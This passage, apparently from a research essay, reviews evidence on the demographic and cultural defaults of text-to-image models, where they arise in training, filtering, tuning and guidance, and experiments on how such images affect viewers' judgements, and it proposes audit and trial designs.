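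Much less is known about what stays the same, partly because institutions are hard to see in a picture. Atmos' *Should AI Help Visualize the Future of the Climate Crisis?* includes an image from a prompt for "a world where humans are kind to each other", without wars or climate crises. Much of that prompt concerns things that are absent, so a picture of an ordinary park would satisfy it. Similarly, a picture of a green city is compatible with both present and new property law, so the lack of a visible new law doesn't make it a defense of the present one.

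Some institutions are visible in generated images. Jääskeläinen, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, studied 180 images from Stable Diffusion XL, ten for each of 18 prompts. "A worker" wore a hard hat on a building site, and "an executive" wore a suit. Law enforcement officials were white men, commonly with American flags behind them. The rich were mostly white men, some with dollar signs in the background. Viewers can infer rank and authority from such details, so an auditor could record these details in pictures of better societies.

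Jääskeläinen and colleagues also asked for an Indian nurse, and found that the images showed a different face in nearly the same hospital. By contrast, some systems add snow and pines to images for any prompt about Finland. An audit would therefore need to test prompts that name a country separately from prompts that don't.

### An audit that would fill the gap

Four prompts would separate the effect of "better" from the effect of a future date: "a society", "a society in 2060", "a better society" and "a better society in 2060". If solar panels and towers appear equally often in images from the two 2060 prompts, the date is the cause. Each prompt should have five wordings, some without the word "future". "Utopia" should be tested separately because it has its own literary and artistic tradition.

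These prompts would probably produce many distant city views, which show little about how people live. The audit should therefore add four closer scenes: people at work, a household at home, a group making a decision, and someone getting medical care. Each would have two versions, one set in "a society" and the other in "a better society". That makes twelve prompts in all.

Twenty images per wording would give 100 images per prompt from each model in each language. Images from the same wording tend to resemble each other, so the margin of error could be somewhat wider than the usual 10 percentage points, and the auditor should also publish results for each wording. With six models and four languages, the total would be 28,800 images, about as many as in the audit of human values.

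The auditor should test current open and commercial models from several countries. Native speakers should write the prompts in each language, such as English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The auditor should leave out any language that a model doesn't officially support. Smaller additional runs could name a country in the prompt. The auditor should save every expanded prompt, run open models with and without prompt expansion, and count refusals.

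Apparent age, sex, skin tone and visible disability would go on the list of labels, as would energy, transport, plants, and old and new buildings. Institutions need labels of their own:

| Institution | Signs to record | What the signs can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Jobs people are doing, robots doing jobs, someone supervising | Pay, hours, who owns the business |
| Property | Fences, private gardens, shared spaces, shops, advertising | Who owns the shared spaces, what homes cost |
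| Family | Number of adults, generations, who is caring for whom | Legal rights, whether people chose the arrangement |
| Political power | Police, cameras, uniform dress, meetings, who is speaking | Who can vote, whether the dress is compulsory |

Labellers should be able to answer "can't tell" for every item. If 90% of a model's images of a better society show nothing about work, that is worth reporting, but it isn't evidence that work has stayed the same. At least two people from different countries should label a sample of the images by hand. The auditor should use machine labels only for items where those people agree with each other and with the machine.

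For comparison, the auditor could ask several hundred people who speak the same languages to each describe one picture of a better society, then label the descriptions the same way as the images. People might also mention courts, wages or free time that no picture could show, which would give a rough measure of how much of an ideal is lost in an image.

A pilot study could use existing images. O'Neill and colleagues have published those from their climate study as *Generative AI imagery for "How does GenAI 'see' climate change"*, and the pilot could start by labelling how the net zero images depict work, property and power.

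## Where do these defaults come from?

An audit can show that a model draws successful people as men at desks, but not why. The pattern could come from the pictures that developers collect or from a later step, such as captioning, filtering, training, tuning, prompt expansion or sampling. Most of the evidence on these steps concerns the sex of people shown in different jobs, which is easier to count than kinds of home or ideas of success.

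### What is in the training pictures

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from the public LAION collections, so outsiders can examine the images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used programs to label nearly 200 million people in one of these collections. The programs labeled about 42% of them as men and 35% as women. They labeled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share labeled as Black, the next largest group, but couldn't assign a race to more than half of the people.

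A newer collection has a similar geographic skew. For *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) started with 2.9 billion captioned images from open sources, reduced them to 103.8 million and published each step. They had an image-reading model label a sample of about 5 million. European and North American contexts dominated, and adults far outnumbered children and old people, but men and women were roughly balanced. That overall balance doesn't guarantee that a model will depict an even mix of engineers or nurses, because its output depends on who appears in the images captioned with the prompt's words.

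*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* tested whether the share of women in training images predicts their share in generated images. The researchers took more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the share of women in the training images whose captions used each word. They then generated 100 images per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and calculated the share of women in those. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, and in a linear fit, the training share explained about 64% of the variation between words in the generated share.

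This is good evidence that defaults follow the data, but it doesn't mean the data cause 64% of the bias. A model that drew every kind of person as male 20 percentage points more often than its training images did would still fit a straight line perfectly. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

### Captions that name only the exception

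People tend to mention what is unusual. A photo of two husbands may get the caption "a gay couple", while a photo of a husband and wife is just "a couple". The named case is called marked and the unnamed one unmarked. *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2024) applies this distinction to image models and treats the white man in a professional job as a typical unmarked case. A model learns from pairs of pictures and captions, so it may learn that "couple" means a man and a woman even if its training images include many gay couples.

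In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that captions in the LAION dataset mentioned the person's sex for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. If, hypothetically, 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training images were women, about 6 women and 56 men would have captions that don't mention their sex. Women would be 20% of all mechanics but only about 10% of those whose captions don't mention sex.

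The real figures for engineers follow this pattern. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images, but 10% in the images whose captions didn't mention sex. Women also made up 10% of the engineers Stable Diffusion generated.

Nobody appears to have done the same count for captions about couples, so the explanation is an inference in their case. But it is consistent with the output of the Flux variant, which drew two men for most "gay couple" prompts but never for "a romantic couple".

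Developers increasingly replace web captions with machine-written ones, which could weaken this effect. If a captioning model writes "a man in a dark suit" for every such man, the captions no longer omit that he is male. Aubin and colleagues used four captioning models, one for short captions and three for long descriptions. They tested how captions affect image quality and how closely images follow prompts, but not who appears in the images.

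### Stock photos and words like "success"

Stock photography may matter more for abstract words than for concrete ones. Plenty of people post pictures of their dogs, but few would caption a family photo "success". Photographers who sell pictures to advertisers have good reason to attach that word to a man in a suit. If stock photos supply many of the captions containing "happy" or "success", a model will learn to associate those words with the kinds of images advertisers buy.

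The evidence for this is circumstantial. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.2 billion images from LAION-5B and found that 25 web domains supplied about 36% of them. These domains were mainly online shops, web hosts and stock sites such as Getty Images. Some of the LAION captions that Seshadri and colleagues quote also read like stock photo descriptions, such as "Teacher smiling in classroom, portrait".

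On the other hand, when Aubin and colleagues blocked a list of domains that included Shutterstock, Dreamstime and Getty, they lost only 2.42 million images, about 2% of those left at that stage. Stock photos could still have a large effect on particular words, for example by making up most of the pictures captioned "successful". A list of agency domains would also miss stock photos on the websites of companies that buy them.

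Researchers could check this by counting which sites supply the LAION images whose captions contain "successful". They could also train a model on MONET and prompt it for a successful person. If it still generated a man at a desk, that would show the default can arise without pictures hosted by stock agencies.

### Filtering for looks

Developers often use a scoring program to discard unattractive training images. One of the most widely used is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Aubin and colleagues dropped small images and those scoring below 5.0 from MONET's two largest sources, which left about 91 million of 2.8 billion images. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that in a smaller LAION-based collection, the aesthetic filter removed more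 images than any other step except the size filter. Paintings and professional-looking photographs scored high, while drab images and those full of text scored low.

Taylor and colleagues examined which images pass a stricter cut-off of 6.5, which researchers commonly use to select for high quality. Images with captions mentioning women passed more often than chance would predict, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Of roughly 625,000 images above the cut-off, 15,706 had captions with "woman" or "women", 102 had "gay" or "gays", and 20 had "lesbian" or "lesbians". The predictor also scored every work from the Metropolitan Museum's African, Oceanian and Islamic collections below 6.5. It was trained mainly on ratings from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

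Filtering of this kind could help explain why generated pictures look polished and why gay couples are rare in them. It is a poor explanation for why some models draw men by default, because it favours captions that mention women.

Its effect on race is harder to judge. Captions mentioning Asian or African people passed more often than those mentioning Europeans, but Taylor and colleagues point out that captions may seldom mention that someone is white. The images that pass could therefore show mostly white people without the captions revealing it.

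Aubin and colleagues also trained one model on MONET and another on a random sample of the unfiltered images. The MONET model scored better on how its images looked and how well they followed prompts, but the researchers didn't compare the people in the two models' images.

### Do models exaggerate their data?

If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model draws, training seems to have made the imbalance worse. Researchers call this bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues measured it as

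A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For the engineers, A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. Across 62 jobs, the average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points.

But this compares short prompts that don't mention sex with captions that often do. The team repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts:

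| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar captions that don't mention sex | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure understates the model's amplification, because more than half of the captions mention sex and the model followed those captions 98% of the time. When the team counted only captions that didn't mention sex, amplification was 2.05 points. Most, but not all, of the apparent amplification in this model therefore came from the mismatch between captions and prompts.

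The labels add some uncertainty. The team labeled the images with a program that discarded any image if its confidence was below 90%. That rule badly distorted one of the bias scores in Lyu and colleagues' test. Here it applied to both the training and the generated images, so some of the error may cancel out.

Researchers still disagree about whether image models exaggerate the demographic skew in their data. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) says they typically do. Either way, a user who asks for pictures of an engineer gets mostly men. The answer matters more to developers, because rewriting captions might reduce an imbalance that comes from the captions but not one that comes from elsewhere in the system.

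Different models can also have similar defaults. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.29 million images that five open models generated from 3,217 everyday prompts. The proportions of men and women were similar across the models, with more men overall. Women appeared in about 88% of the baby care images and 3% of the mowing images. Overlapping training data could explain the similarity, but all five models belong to the Flux and Stable Diffusion families, so their developers may also have used similar methods.

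Developers can also pass on defaults by training a model on another model's pictures. About 13% of MONET is synthetic. In a smaller experiment, Aubin and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. A score for how much the pictures varied was 0.59 with either no synthetic images or 75%, but fell to 0.47 when all were synthetic. The real images came from ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs, so the result may not hold for pictures of families or ideals.

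### Tuning models to people's preferences

After the main training, developers usually tune an image model towards pictures that people prefer, a step that *SPROUT* (2026) calls standard. They generate several images per prompt, compare them and adjust the model towards the winners. People can make the comparisons, but developers often use a reward model instead, which is a program that scores images, usually after training on earlier human choices. To train one reward model, ImageReward, people ranked pictures that Stable Diffusion had made. Judges can only choose among the pictures they are shown, so if every picture of success shows an office, they cannot choose one that shows a workshop.

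In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which pictures several reward models score higher. They took pictures of people from different groups, paired them with prompts that didn't mention a group, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With ImageReward and another reward model, HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people changed into ones that a classifier labelled white. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures of women changed into pictures of men. Pictures of jobs also tended to score higher when they showed the sex that holds most of those jobs in American employment statistics.

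These effects are large, but the researchers changed only the noise and did not tune a model. Developers can also limit how far tuning moves a model from its original state, so a tuned model might shift much less.

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) objects that earlier audits didn't separate a preference for a group from a preference for fidelity (technical image quality). For example, if an image model draws dark skin badly, a reward model could give the picture a lower score because of its flaws, not the person's race. The remedy would then be to improve how the image model draws dark skin, but tuning it on those scores could still make dark-skinned people rarer in its images.

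Some of the preference may come from the human judges. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video models, found gender and ethnicity biases in collections of human choices. It then examined how these biases carry over into image reward models, using pictures of people baking whose stated sex and ethnicity varied.

Tuning can also reduce variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that current methods often push models towards a narrow range of high-scoring pictures, such as images all in one style or all overexposed. The researchers suggest this happens because tuning exploits the biases of the reward model. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) also describes reduced variety as a common result of pushing a reward too far. One of the rewards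 it uses is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, so the same taste could affect a model twice, first in the choice of training images and then in tuning. Both papers measure variety in how pictures look, not in the ways of life they show.

The audit of human values fits this explanation but doesn't test it. The newer FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had average breadths of 3.30 to 4.14 prototypes, against 7.64 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. In De Rosa Palmini and colleagues' steering experiment, the ordinary pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image also scored higher for looks than those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (6.12 and 6.18 against 5.41). One would expect both results if the developers of the newer models had traded variety for attractiveness. But the models also differ in their data, design and sampling, so a proper test would compare a single model's pictures of "a successful person"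 before and after tuning.

### What prompt expansion adds

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* decoded the text that an image model's built-in language model produced from a prompt. Removing the system prompt made words associated with demographic groups much less common in that text, and the pictures tended to match the demographic details in it. Because the user's prompt stayed the same, the change is direct evidence that the system prompt can create part of a default before the model starts drawing.

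In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) found that language models can also make pictures more varied and less biased by modifying the prompts given to Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. The effect depends on what the language model adds, such as the snow and pines that Urman and colleagues found in prompts about Finland.

A longer prompt doesn't necessarily produce more varied people. Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write short stories about judges, pastors, rappers and poets without mentioning names or demographic details, then turn the stories into pictures with DALL-E 3. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men, although women appeared in the background of most pictures. Ferreira suggests that the extra detail bypassed OpenAI's measures for varying the people shown. But the study didn't test short prompts on the same system,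 so it can't show that length was the cause.

### How guidance favours the typical

At the last step, many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance to make the picture fit the prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅. The program then combines the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + w [ε(z_t, y) − ε(z_t, ∅)]

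The part in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. If w is 1, the result is the estimate with the prompt. If w is larger, the program exaggerates the difference, so the picture moves towards whatever distinguishes pictures of "a successful person" from pictures in general. Suits and desks may distinguish them better than a kitchen does, so a successful person in a kitchen becomes less likely.

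Guidance can turn a moderate imbalance into an extreme one without any further training, as a toy example shows. Suppose a model draws 70% men and 30% women for some prompt when w is 1, and equal numbers when the prompt is empty. Suppose also that pictures within each group fit the prompt equally well. In theory, guidance then raises the odds of a man, which are 7 to 3, to the power of w. When w is 2, the odds become 49 to 9, or about 84% men. When w is 3, they become 343 to 27, or about 93% men. Real models don't follow this rule exactly.

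Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompt and the empty prompt, so it doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose the model draws 60% women for an empty prompt and 55% for "a journalist". The prompt makes men slightly more likely, and guidance amplifies that shift. With w at 3, the same calculation gives about 45% women, so men become the majority.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry. The researchers generated pictures of 33 jobs with the same models, changing only the strength of guidance. In FLUX.2, the share of women in a job varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points between settings. For 25 jobs with American workforce figures, they compared the weakest and strongest settings, using four wordings per job. Stronger guidance increased the majority sex's share in 96.2%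 of the cases where men are the real-world majority, but in only 39.6% of those where women are.

The researchers traced this to the empty prompt, which leaned towards women. When FLUX.2 drew a job with less than about 63% women at weak guidance, stronger guidance tended to shift it towards men. When the team moved the empty prompt towards men, that threshold fell to 50% and the asymmetry shrank.

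This is some of the clearest causal evidence for any stage, but guidance explains only part of the skew. Adjusting the empty prompt for each job roughly halved the variation between settings in FLUX.2, from 15.9 points to 8.4. At the worst setting, the share of women was still an average of 36 points from an even split, down from 44.3.

### Causes in closed models

Nobody has traced one default through every stage of a single model. The evidence on captions comes from early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data are public, while the best evidence on guidance comes from Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2. Changing one setting in a finished model shows that guidance and system prompts can alter who appears. The link between captions and defaults is well supported but correlational. Stock photos, aesthetic filtering and preference tuning may help produce the man at the desk, but this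 is still an inference.

Even when a model can be downloaded, its training data may be secret. Taylor and colleagues note that the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is described only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the caption analysis for this model.

Outsiders can't inspect the training data or tuning of closed commercial models. Gemini drew mostly women for "a person" and GPT Image drew mostly men, but the difference could come from the data, the tuning or hidden instructions. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) found that unrelated Midjourney prompts with unfamiliar words often produced nearly the same picture. For example, "Pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman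 with a cloud over her face. They suggest that the model falls back on common visual patterns when it doesn't recognise a word, but they couldn't test this without access to Midjourney's data.

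## Do such images change what people want or believe?

Someone who keeps seeing success depicted as a man at a desk may come to think of success that way, or may notice the pictures as little as most people notice stock photos. The concept of aspirational harm, which Fazelpour and Magnani illustrated with pictures meant to show Iranian schoolgirls in 2040, depends on the assumption that images affect what people can imagine. Experiments have begun to test parts of that assumption.

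### How a picture could narrow imagination

Fazelpour and Magnani start from the psychological concept of an affordance, which is what an environment makes possible for a particular person. A flight of stairs affords climbing to most people, but not to a wheelchair user or a parent with a pushchair. By analogy, an aspirational affordance is the way a shared concept, image or story makes some possibilities easier for a person to imagine and aim for, and others harder. This also depends on the person, so a college advertisement may suggest a fulfilling career to two students, but perhaps only the one with enough money and support will take the idea seriously.

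People usually consider only a few of the many ways the future could go. Pictures they have seen many times come to mind more easily, and things that come to mind easily tend to seem more likely. Under the proposed mechanism, a frequently repeated picture could therefore make one future seem realistic while others never occur to people, even if they don't believe what the picture shows.

Aspirational harm happens when AI output distorts or reduces the available images and stories so much that a group becomes less able to imagine who they could be, how society could differ, or how to get there. Fazelpour and Magnani distinguish it from two more familiar harms. A system that associates "computer scientist" with men could cause all three. It portrays women as less technical, which is a representational harm because it shows a group as lesser. If a recruiter's software mistakes women who are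 computer scientists for teachers, they lose job opportunities, which is an allocative harm because a group gets less. If girls who keep seeing such output stop considering the career, that is an aspirational harm.

To show that aspirational harm can occur alone, they imagine an AI careers adviser that encourages girls to go into science and engineering by telling them about successful women. It treats the women with respect, but they all followed a similar path and succeeded by being resilient in workplaces full of men. A girl who wants a different kind of engineering career gets little help imagining one. Similarly, pictures that always show women caring for others can narrow what girls imagine, even if the pictures are flattering and statistically accurate. An audit that only counted the women or checked for insults would not detect this harm.

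Fazelpour and Magnani argue that a representational harm occurs as soon as a picture shows a group as lesser, whatever effect the picture has. An aspirational harm occurs only if people become less able to imagine something, so an audit of pictures alone cannot establish it. Fazelpour and Magnani accept that skewed output does not reliably predict what viewers will believe, because the effect depends on who is looking and what they already think.

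### Why AI might have more influence than advertising

Advertisements and films have long promoted ideals, but Fazelpour and Magnani give three reasons to be especially concerned about AI. The first is that AI output is often personalised and private. Many people see the same advertisement and can criticise it together, but someone who asks a chatbot to help picture their ideal life gets an answer made for them that few others will see. This reason is more convincing for long conversations with chatbots than for image defaults. A model that draws the same man at a desk for everyone isn't personalising its output, and people can criticise its pictures publicly once someone publishes them.

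The second reason is that AI tools are spreading through industries such as advertising, film, fashion and game design, so people can see a model's defaults without using the model or knowing that a designer did. These tools may also give each designer more ideas while making different designers' work more alike.

The third is that only a few companies supply the most widely used models. When many publishers and studios produce images, one studio's odd ideal has little effect because others offer alternatives. If a handful of models produce a large share of all pictures, even an accidental pattern in one of them could become the norm. Fazelpour and Magnani argue that a few companies still control most of the computing power, data and tuning methods, even though anyone can download an open model, and that personalising a closed one only lets users choose from what it already offers.

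The audits support this argument only in part. The opposite gender defaults of Gemini and GPT Image, for example, partly offset each other. But defaults that nearly all models share, such as the tendency to show young adults, can't cancel out, and adding more suppliers wouldn't help much if the new models were trained on similar pictures and tuned in similar ways.

### Guessing who does a job

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested whether generated faces change people's estimates of facts. They ran four experiments in which American participants each looked at six pictures and then answered a question. In one, the pictures showed accountants, mathematicians or tailors, and participants estimated what percentage of Americans in that job are men. Some participants saw six men from Stable Diffusion XL, and others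 saw three men and three women from a version the researchers had tuned to produce more varied people. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

In the other experiments, people estimated what share of people in a profession are white, how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. In all four experiments, people who saw the varied pictures gave less stereotyped estimates than people who saw no pictures. The ordinary pictures made estimates more stereotyped in every experiment except the one on white professionals, where they had no significant effect. Telling people that the pictures came from AI rather than from an artist made no significant difference.

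Part of the effect in the beard experiment may come from the task itself. Participants had to describe the facial hair of six men just before estimating how many Middle Eastern men have beards, so some may have based their estimates on those six. A less stereotyped estimate also isn't necessarily more accurate.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a less direct task. They prompted Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants then saw photographs of six real people at a time (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. After 100 rounds, they viewed the generated headshots three at a time, for 1.5 seconds per set, and then repeated the task. The study had 100 participants, including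 a control group that viewed fractals (abstract patterns) instead of the headshots.

People chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the headshots and 38.2% afterwards. In the control group, the share fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes is about 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13), or 0.46 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small to medium effect. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave the same result.

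Both studies are good evidence that viewing skewed pictures for a few minutes can change people's judgements about who does a job. Neither measured who participants thought should do the job or whether they would want it themselves. Some participants may also have treated the pictures as information about the world. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI system can be rational for someone who believes it is accurate, even if it turns out to be biased.

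### Attractive faces and ordinary job applicants

The largest recent study of both what image models depict by default and how it affects viewers is *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems from 12 developers. Most prompts named a nationality or racial group, a sex and a job, such as a Korean female pharmacist, but none mentioned looks. The researchers then cropped out hair, clothes and background and asked 550 American adults to rate the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7.

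People gave photographs of real people an average attractiveness rating of 3.10. They rated faces from all 23 systems with enough rated faces higher, by 0.34 points for Stable Diffusion 3 at the low end and 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5 at the high end. Programs that estimate attractiveness scored newer versions from OpenAI and Midjourney closer to ordinary photographs, but the human ratings hardly changed for OpenAI and rose for Midjourney. The researchers trust the human ratings more here because the programs' scores matched them only moderately well.

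For every system, both of the main scoring programs also gave higher scores to faces generated from prompts for white people than to those from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. A scoring program trained on biased ratings could produce such a gap, so Alvero and colleagues ran the same programs on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces was much smaller in the photographs than in the generated images: 0.23 compared with 0.61 on one program's scale, and 0.38 compared with 0.74 on the other's. Bias in the scoring programs therefore can't explain the whole gap in the generated images.

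To test the effect on viewers, the team had 570 American adults assess applicants for a customer service job. Everyone first rated the same four applicants, which showed how strict each person was. Everyone then rated the same twelve new applicants with ordinary photographs, mixed with eight others whose faces depended on the participant's group. One group saw unedited photographs of eight real people, another saw retouched versions of them, and the third saw eight generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Each applicant's written qualifications were the same in every group.

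These are the results for the twelve applicants that everyone saw:

| Rating of the same twelve applicants | With unedited faces | With retouched faces | With AI faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability for the job (1 to 7) | 5.26 | 5.26 | 5.07 |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.22 | 5.23 | 5.00 |
| Chosen for an interview | 77.4% | 78.2% | 72.5% |

After adjusting for how strict participants were, the AI faces lowered suitability by 0.15 points and trustworthiness by 0.17. The effects are small, and two of the three are barely statistically significant. But the researchers preregistered their main analysis, and all three results point the same way. A drop of five percentage points in the chance of an interview would matter to real job applicants.

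The experiment can't show whether the effect came from the faces being artificial or from their being beautiful. The AI faces had an average attractiveness rating of 5.75, compared with 2.99 for the unedited photographs. The retouching only smoothed and brightened the skin, so its lack of effect is unsurprising. A fourth group who saw equally attractive real people would have separated the two explanations. The AI faces also differed from the photographs in ethnicity. The researchers chose the AI faces for their looks, so ordinary generated faces might have less effect.

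The researchers found no sign that the effect grew with each attractive face or was strongest just after one, as might be expected if the pictures worked simply by raising people's standards. However, the experiment may have been too small to detect such patterns.

Pictures can evidently change judgements in more than one way. The headshots of financial managers made real people who resembled them seem more likely to hold the job, while the attractive faces made the ordinary applicants seem less suitable by comparison. So we can't assume that viewers simply accept what a picture shows.

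### Car-free streets and flooded cities

The experiments that come closest to testing pictures of a better society used pictures of city streets. Dubey, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies*, wrote an imaginary bill to expand public transport, pavements, and bus and cycle lanes. In two studies, they showed 3,129 Americans photographs of well-known streets as they are now. Depending on their group, participants then read a short description of each street after the change, saw a simple cartoon of the change, or saw a realistic AI picture of the redesigned street. The researchers didn't tell participants that AI had made the pictures.

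In the first study, average support on a scale from 1 to 10 was 5.4 with text, 6.0 with cartoons and 6.4 with AI pictures. Simple cartoons thus raised support by 0.6 points over text, more than half of the one-point gain with AI pictures. Among the Republicans who saw AI pictures, 32.5% said they would sign a petition for the bill, compared with about 17% in each of the other groups, but there were only 83 of them. The second study used different pictures and again found higher support overall, but not all of its results for Republicans were significant.

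Participants in the second study also rated how well the material helped them imagine what the bill would do. The AI pictures scored 8.4 out of 10, the text 7.0 and the cartoons 6.6. This supports the idea of an aspirational affordance, and here the pictures widened what people could imagine. It is weaker evidence about defaults, because Dubey and colleagues chose what the pictures should show and edited images of real streets to match. It is also much easier to support an imaginary bill in a two-minute survey than to support roadworks outside one's home.

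Pictures of a bad future have been less persuasive. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, ran three experiments with 2,580 people. They paired a call for climate action with AI images of floods, wildfires and hurricanes, and measured how willing participants were to accept personal sacrifices such as higher fuel taxes or meat prices. In the first two experiments, participants saw the text alone, with a simplified illustration, or with a highly realistic image.

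The realistic images made people more afraid, sad and guilty, and people who felt these emotions more strongly were more willing to make sacrifices. But the images also made people feel pressured, and those who resented the pressure were less willing. The two reactions roughly cancelled out. In the first experiment, willingness averaged 4.2 with text alone and 4.5 with realistic images, a difference that chance could explain. The second experiment also found no significant difference between the groups.

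The third experiment asked some participants whether they thought the image was a photograph. When the image had no label and people suspected AI or weren't sure, seeing it reduced their willingness to make sacrifices. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to suspect AI. People who suspect AI may already distrust climate campaigns, and adjusting for age, gender and political views may not fully account for that.

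The two teams used different policies, messages and image models at different times, so their results don't establish that hopeful pictures work better than frightening ones. AlDahoul and colleagues found no effect of an AI label on estimates about jobs, but viewers may care more about where an image came from when a campaign uses it to persuade them.

### Do people notice?

People may find it harder to resist the influence of AI images if they can't recognise them. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites recent studies in which people distinguished AI content from real content only slightly better than chance. People did much better in a separate test by Alvero and colleagues, correctly identifying the eight attractive AI faces from the hiring experiment 79% of the time. Unusually beautiful faces may be easier to spot than ordinary ones, so this figure may not apply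 to most generated images.

Knowing that AI made an image doesn't necessarily protect people from its influence. Glickman and Sharot told participants that Stable Diffusion had produced the images of financial managers, and the participants' choices still shifted. In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots was heading to the right, and saw estimates from an accurate algorithm and a biased one. The two algorithms influenced them about equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. That task involved numbers instead of pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about images.

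### What AI images replace

People already see huge numbers of pictures in films, advertising and search results. The control group in the experiment on financial managers saw fractals, not stock photos of financial managers. The experiment therefore shows that pictures of mostly white men can change people's choices, but not that AI has made the situation worse. If an advertiser replaces a stock photo of a man in a suit with a generated one, the change may not affect viewers.

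The effect could be harmful if a generated picture of an American kitchen replaces a photograph of a local one, or helpful if a more varied set of pictures replaces a narrow one. Nobody can tell which is more common without knowing what publishers would have used instead. Nobody can tell from the number of images generated either, because many may be seen only by the person who asked for them.

### Testing for lasting change

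These experiments measured people's reactions soon after they saw the pictures. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the shift in judgement lasts. No participant was asked to describe a successful life or a good society, so the experiments don't show whether image models change those ideals.

Research on television suggests that images can have lasting effects. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of beauty ideals in image models, describes a study of Fiji's largest island, where television arrived in the mid-1990s. Eating disorders had been extremely rare there, and people generally admired fuller figures. After Western programmes arrived, eating disorders became much more common among ethnic Fijian girls, some of whom wanted to look like the characters. Other changes on the island could have contributed, and years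 of television drama are very different from occasional generated pictures. But the study followed a real change in what people saw and looked for effects on what they wanted, and research on AI images would need to do the same.

An image service could run a trial with volunteer users. For a year, it would randomly give some its usual defaults and others a much wider range of scenes. A third group would use ordinary image search, which would help to show whether AI pictures have more effect than the pictures they replace. At the start, at the end and six months later, everyone would describe a successful person and a better society in their own words. Researchers could calculate the breadth of each group's descriptions as they do for a model's pictures. They should also ask about decisions, such as which courses people apply for, because someone can learn to describe an ideal without wanting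 it.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose researchers compare two groups on an average score, such as support for a policy, and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. An effect as large as the one Glickman and Sharot found, 0.46, needs only about 74 people per group. A lasting effect would probably be smaller, and if d is 0.1, each group needs about 1,570. If 30% of users drop out during the trial, the service would have to recruit about 2,240 per group.

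Even this trial would miss influence that spreads through whole industries, because people in every group would still see the same advertisements and films. Researchers could test for it by randomly assigning schools to use textbooks with different illustrations and following the pupils' career plans for several years. This would also test Glickman and Sharot's concern that children may adopt the biases of AI systems more readily than adults.

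## Can a picture of an ideal be neutral?

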